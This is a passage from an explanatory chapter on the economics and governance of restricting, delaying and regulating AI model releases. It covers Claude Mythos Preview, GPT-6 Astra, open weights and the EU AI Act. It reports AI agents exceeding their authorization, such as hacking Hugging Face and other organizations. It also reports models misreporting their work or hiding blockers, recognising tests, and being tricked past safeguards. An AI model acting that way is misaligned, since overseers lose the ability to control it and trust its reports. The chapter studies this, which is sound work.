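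Someone who thinks even a 10% risk is too high will therefore find it hard to defend that view with a moderately cautious decision rule alone. She could doubt that a launch would bring such long lives, or argue that such lives would be worth much less than Bostrom assumes. If she accepts his estimate of the benefits, her strongest arguments are that future people count and that nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives without their consent.

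## Restricted and open release: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and open-weight models

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as one event that exposes everyone at once. Companies releasing today's AI models can instead admit some customers before others, and they can block some of a model's abilities. Both are forms of *restricted release*. The least restrictive option is to publish *open weights*, the model's parameters, for anyone to download and run. The developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

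Each group of users and each ability has its own benefit and risk. Suppose a model would bring total benefits of 100 and a catastrophe would do 10,000 in harm, roughly as in the release example. Most of the risk comes from one ability, writing code that exploits flaws in other people's software.

| Use | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by security professionals | 5 | 0 | 5 |
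| Ordinary work by everyone else | 75 | 0.1% | 65 |
| Exploits written by vetted security professionals | 15 | 0.05% | 10 |
| Exploits written by everyone else | 5 | 1.5% | −145 |

Releasing everything to everyone has an expected value of −65, so a developer who could only release all of it or none should withhold it. But blocking only the last use gives an expected value of 80 and sacrifices benefits of 5. This restriction has the highest expected value, so a developer can justify it without a precautionary rule.

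Some members of the public get around such blocks by tricking the model into helping them. If a fifth of the blocked risk gets through, the value falls from 80 to 50. If more than about 43% gets through, the developer does better by serving only the security professionals.

### GPT-2 in stages

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, in stages. In February, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers and watched how people used the smaller ones.

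*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the results. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave news articles written by the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the third version and 6.07 for the second. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's writing. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

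That could mean the caution worked or that it was unnecessary. Judging by the scores, most of any danger came with the third version in August. That same month, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's restriction therefore delayed access to a model of this size by about six months, not nine. The delay gave researchers time to study misuse and detection, and made others wait for a model that seems to have done little harm.

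### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview seven years later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic and its partners had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

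Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven partners received it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to software makers first because it thought that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse, and that other developers would soon have similar models. If it had kept the model to itself, software makers would have been no better prepared when those models arrived. Early access let them repair flaws before attackers could find them.

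The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked Anthropic's claims. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

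The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. That ability is a threat to small hospitals, but the tests don't show what would happen at a well-defended bank.

Outside researchers questioned how special Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly at exploiting flaws that were already known. Epoch was less sure that it was much better at finding them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models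 could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Some of the benefit credited to Mythos Preview may therefore have come from the sudden increase in spending on searching for flaws.

### What the head start achieved

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 400 in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

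Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic answers that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the claims for months. Some independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which counted serious flaws in the public records of 21 notable organizations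 and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. This confirms that companies were finding many more flaws, but it doesn't show that they needed Mythos Preview to find them.

The restriction kept the model from everyone else, including people who wanted it for work unrelated to security. On 9 June, Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, a related model that passes some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The delay was therefore about nine weeks for ordinary work and longer for advanced security work. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager said that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the blocks would catch some legitimate work too.

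Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. The roughly 200 organizations with access were therefore at most 0.2% of those who might benefit.

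In August the company found a way to share some of the benefit with less of the risk. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run a newer version, Mythos 5, in the background. Customers receive a list of suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In terms of the table, this separates repairing flaws from exploiting them, though both depend on the same skill. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work.

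### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted abilities more than users. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them
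- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In tests by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

The company worried that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might attack something without anyone asking it to. The second had already happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI built a similar test with bait targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the bait in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Vetting customers does little to prevent unrequested attacks, because a trustworthy customer can still lose control of a model.

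Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the release two days later. A limited set of organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, received Astra first. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak's lower tier, Daybreak Blue.

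Anthropic had judged its safeguards too weak to offer Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI judged its own strong enough for Astra. When OpenAI tested its safeguards with requests designed to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. OpenAI therefore also filters requests and watches for suspicious accounts.

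The public got most of Astra's benefits within weeks, but OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate users' harmless work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring the model whenever it uses tools takes significant computing power.

Security professionals gave up more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were already running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that the level of access greatly affected how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a complete attack from several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the test requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users of Daybreak Blue. A specially trained version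 completed 95.0% for users of the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, which helps with reviewing code or investigating a break-in, but the model itself still refuses almost all of the advanced requests.

### Wider access since October

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a version of Astra trained for security work. The model is also rated Critical, and at first only selected Daybreak Red customers can use it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks in one test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. Two months after Astra's release, most of the programme's users still could not use OpenAI's models for the most advanced security work.

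OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla had already repaired hundreds of flaws with the help of earlier models. Each better model can reveal flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need access to each one before attackers have an equivalent.

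They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,300 per flaw, which a defender could easily afford, as would a criminal group with a similar model.

Access has also widened to governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users. A European review used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

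### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later, close a customer's account or switch the model off. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* quotes notices showing that the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. Nobody could have suspended access to the model if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

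Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. But open weights let researchers study a model closely, and let a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. Users don't have to fear that a developer or government will cut off their access.

Publishing weights is therefore like the irreversible release in the two-period example, where waiting has option value if people can learn about the danger in the meantime. OpenAI used this reasoning in July 2025, when it postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 so that it could run more safety tests. It published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

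*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous the larger model could become if misused. They retrained it to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

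This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because people who wanted to misuse the model would remove its refusals. But it shows only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods. People can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist, so a worst-case estimate may become too low after release.

### Counting only the added risk

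OpenAI compared its model with other open models because much of the harm from misuse might happen anyway. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects almost nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They want developers and regulators to count only the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not measured this added risk.

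The argument is sound for a single decision, since expected value depends on what changes when the developer acts. But it also applies to benefits, because users gain little from a second model if an equally good one is already available. In the release example, an added risk of 0.1 percentage points lowers expected value by about 10, so the added benefit must exceed that. A developer who counts the whole benefit but only the added risk biases the comparison in favour of release.

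An open model also has to be compared with something people can misuse in the same way. Users can retrain an open model to answer harmful requests, so it poses a different risk from a closed model of the same ability that refuses them. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 shows how capable gpt-oss is, but comparing it with other open models is more useful for judging the added risk.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds also allows small risks to accumulate over a series of releases, as in Stefánsson's example of farm chemicals. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. A regulator who limited the total risk would have to hold later developers to a stricter standard than earlier ones.

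### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities out of general use only until an open model can do the same things. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had taken about three months on average to match the best closed ones on a broad measure of ability. Its 2024 estimate, which used different methods, was about a year.

The gap may be longer for an unusually capable model. Suppose open models trail the general trend by three months, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. An open model should then match it after about ten months, in February 2027. If open models trail by a year, it should take 19 months. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's seven-month figure alone widens the first estimate to between six and 16 months. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to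 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

The time is useful only if people use it to repair software. Even if all 75 repairs to open-source software came in the six weeks after the April announcement, fixing the other 455 reported flaws at that rate would also take until February 2027, about nine months from late May. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair. But it had another 827 confirmed flaws to report, and users still have to install each repair. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

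Defenders should have better tools by the time open models catch up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they grow more than fourfold in ten months, and an open model that matches Mythos Preview in 2027 would be well behind the best closed models. This is reassuring mainly for organizations with access to those closed models.

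### Who decides who gets access

Restricted release gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name the organizations it added in June, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

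One reply is that many people benefit without having access. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic says a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people, so starting with them protects far more people than a lottery would. This is a good argument for shared software, but it hardly applies to a water company that depends on old programs nobody else uses.

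Both companies have also offered subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies don't help researchers whose applications the companies reject. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, the limits burden careful defenders more than attackers, and the case for the limits weakens each time a better open model appears.

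The companies also have a commercial interest in selective access because, as Axios observed, it lets them limit dangerous abilities while still earning money from them. AISI's tests are evidence that at least some of the danger is real, but a company that sells access, judges the risk and chooses the customers can easily confuse its own interests with the public's. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish the rules for access and hear appeals, which would answer much of the objection without giving attackers the same tools.

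## Models held back: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delays of November 2026

A developer can also withhold a finished model from all its customers or delay training the next one. OpenAI withheld a finished model in September 2026, and Anthropic announced delays to both release and training in November. Other companies kept releasing models in the meantime, which affects how much a delay can achieve.

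### A model that missed the standard

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, it cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI also found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

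The model was better in one respect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be connected to the failings, because a model that persists after every permitted method has failed may try one that isn't permitted. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard by never going beyond its authorized target in the test that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes.

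Some outside researchers thought the decision was obvious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. All brakes fail occasionally, so a carmaker has to know how often. Baronchelli noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

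Users probably lost little from the delay. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so they waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new model. In the release example, the developer gave up 30 by waiting. If users who already have a good model lose only 3, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points.

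The benefit of the extra weeks is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model and train it further, and GPT-6.2 may be the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI gave the problem its own section, "Blocker Deception", in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

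The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company fixed most of the reporting fault or accepted it the second time.

### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks in the summer, after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual duties, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

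On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced further delays. Scripps News and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describe three measures:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It postponed the general release of some new models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.
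- It will try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

The release delay responds to a known fault, since Anthropic had found that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. But Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that make its models' weights harder to steal. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

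A delay helps only if people use it to reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He thinks current models are capable enough, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, so by his estimate this delay can be only a small part of the solution.

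Amodei called the delays "costly". He considers even six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before.

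The 14-day wait is a precaution against AI that improves itself without human intervention. If a flawed model helps build its successor, it may pass on the flaw or corrupt the tests that should reveal it. The wait would add about 12% to the time between models if each one otherwise took four months, but 47% if each took one month. Even if training took no time, Anthropic could produce at most 26 generations a year. The actual slowdown would be smaller at first, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

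### When a rival carries on

The release example had only one developer. Suppose that waiting costs 15 instead of 30. Further testing still reduces the expected harm by 20, so waiting gains 5. But if a rival has a probability r of exposing people to the same danger anyway, the developer's caution prevents harm only when the rival does not. The gain from waiting alone is

(1 − r) × 20 − 15.

If r is 0.5, waiting alone loses 5. If both companies wait, r is 0 and waiting gains 5. A developer who cannot influence the rival should wait only if r is below 0.25.

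This assumes that the developer loses 15 by waiting whatever the rival does, which is reasonable if the loss is in customers. But the public can use the rival's system while the developer waits. If that system brings the same benefits and the same danger, the public's loss from the wait is also halved, and the wait is worth 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 2.5 to the public. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to go ahead when the public would be better off if it waited. The case for going ahead is stronger if the rival is more careless, because customers who switch to its system face a greater danger.

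The formula also assumes that both systems pose the same danger. This is roughly true when criminals could use either model to write the same attack, but not when only one model has the fault. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Neither release could cause GPT-6.1 to exceed its authority in a customer's files. Unless customers switched to a model with a similar fault, OpenAI's delay prevented as much harm as it would have without rivals.

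Anthropic's pretraining delay is more exposed to competition because it is partly meant to gain time before dangerous abilities arrive, and a rival may develop them first. Anthropic had accepted this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the formula, a long lead keeps r low during a short wait.

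Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this kind of pause "burning a lead" and points out that it can last only as long as the lead does. Anthropic seems to have had little lead in November. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If Anthropic did have little lead, it went further than its revised policy required.

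Amodei's justification is that a company can change what its rivals do. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If Anthropic's example lowered r from 50% to 10%, waiting would gain 3 instead of losing 5. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, but this is weak evidence that rivals would match a delay, because they would have to give up far more.

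### Waiting together

If companies wait together, none loses customers to the others. They may also find it easier to agree than people often assume. Carlsmith imagines that your country and another could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if yours builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, building it first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the other country is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back too.

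Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each will join if he trusts the others to do the same. The release example works the same way, since waiting gains 5 if the rival is certain to wait and loses 15 if the rival is certain to release.

However, suppose a company could also win customers worth more than 5 by releasing its system while its rival waits. Each company would then release its system no matter what it expected the other to do, although both would be better off if both waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust is no longer enough, and the companies would need a binding agreement or a law with penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from releasing.

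More competitors also make restraint harder. If each of five rivals has an independent 25% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 76%. An agreement that leaves several of them out may therefore achieve little.

By the start of September, employees of the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter may help in a stag hunt by showing each company that people at the others want to slow down. Companies also have some reason to listen to their employees, because they compete for staff. But employees cannot commit their employers to a delay. Axios noted that the companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, 13 days before Anthropic announced its November delays.

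Amodei acknowledged in his September plan that Anthropic can do only part of this alone. It could admit evaluators on its own, but shared limits on the rate of progress require coordination among companies in democratic countries. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The last part, an agreement with authoritarian governments, also requires ways to check that they comply. In November, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

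### Too little caution or too much

In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz says Anthropic's version of "the top" is "woefully inadequate". To lead the Race to the Top, Anthropic also takes part in the race to superintelligence, which encourages others to speed up. Amodei admits both this tension and the fact that a company can influence others without being in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for trying to lead.

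He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if everyone took part. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Universal participation would address only the first. Amodei promises to stop if he no longer believes AI can be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why he believes it or how he would discover that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, because the promise means little unless some evidence would lead him to stop. The January review has a similar weakness if being "satisfied" with progress means only that Anthropic's managers feel ready.

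Other critics think the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving. Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, and The Executive Brief reports that the technology journalist Tae Kim dismissed its message as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The timing also invited suspicion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published the call on 5 June, four days after filing confidentially for a share sale and four days before releasing Claude Fable 5. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that being a "responsible AI company" was always "a market position, not a moral one".

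The events of November do not establish why Anthropic delayed the releases. Anthropic completed its $81 billion share sale before it announced the delays, so the announcement could not have raised the price at which it sold those shares. But the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise makes it harder to believe that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice. A company can be right to be cautious even if it profits from caution, but it may stop being cautious when caution is no longer profitable.

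Some people would slow releases but not research. The Stanford professor Andrew B. Hall doubted that a general pause could work for Chinese companies or open-source models, and suggested that an agreement to slow consumer releases might be more realistic. Baronchelli also favours slower deployment while research continues. Slowing only releases gives up less progress, but it does not protect people from models still in development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which a pause in releases would not have prevented.

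Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, thinks the debate about speed focuses on the wrong issue, and he wants governments to set enforceable rules instead. He told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale and read the test results its developer publishes, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November without the delay. If it had been short of computer chips, for instance, the postponement would have looked the same to them. OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided how much to reveal about them. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary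 process. He added that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause.

Companies do report things that embarrass them, though not always promptly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several examples. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, but only about four months after the event and after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

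Independent evaluators inside a company can check more. METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, which gave critics another reason to worry. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators at Anthropic with "employee-like access". With enough access, they could confirm when pretraining begins and whether engineers have moved to safety work. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators check and report, but Anthropic still decides when to start training.

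## Laws on releasing AI: the EU AI Act and proposals for prior approval

OpenAI and Anthropic held back their models under standards they had set themselves and could have relaxed. A law can take that decision away from companies, but lawmakers must then choose who has to prove what, and whether they must prove it before or after release. If a developer must show that a system is safe, any remaining doubt keeps it off the market. Such a rule prevents mistaken approvals but causes some mistaken delays. If a regulator or an injured person must show that the system is harmful, it can stay on the market while doubt remains.

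| Rule | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | The provider shows that the system meets set requirements | Before sale |
| EU duties for the most powerful models | The developer shows that it has assessed and reduced the risks | Before and after release |
| Prior approval | The developer satisfies an outside authority that the risk is acceptable | Before release |
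| Liability | The injured person shows that the developer's carelessness caused the harm | After the harm |

### Graded duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to their intended use and risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Before selling a system for a high-risk use, such as deciding who gets a university place or helping a judge, a company must check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The Act places few or no requirements on most other systems.

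For most high-risk uses, the EU AI Act has the provider check its own system. The provider must show that the system meets the requirements, but it also judges whether it has done so. This causes less delay than outside approval would and gives weaker protection.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to postponing the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The EU thus accepted more mistaken approvals during the delay to spare companies the cost of following unclear rules.

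Postponing the duties can have the higher expected value, depending on how long the postponement lasts. Suppose the duties would prevent harm worth 3 units a month, and complying costs 5 units a month without the standards and 2 with them. Each month of postponement then gains 2 units until the standards arrive and loses 1 afterwards. If they arrive after six months, a six-month postponement gains 12 units, but a 16-month postponement gains only 2. The European Commission had proposed linking the start date to when the standards arrived. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which make it easier for companies to plan. The high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody has been able to measure how much harm they prevent or what compliance costs.

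### Powerful models and acceptable risk

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer doesn't need permission to release such a model, but must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

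A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a signatory must define levels of risk in advance and justify which ones it will accept, with a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. Most leading Western developers signed the chapter, but Meta did not. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

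These criteria work like a cap on the chance of catastrophe, but companies usually define them by what the model can do. A company might decide, for instance, not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards withstand attack by experts. This way, the company doesn't have to make up a probability of catastrophe. But each company sets its own criteria, so a cautious company may have to withhold a model that a bolder one could release.

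Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has to find any problems once a model is on sale. This works reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for open weights that people have already downloaded.

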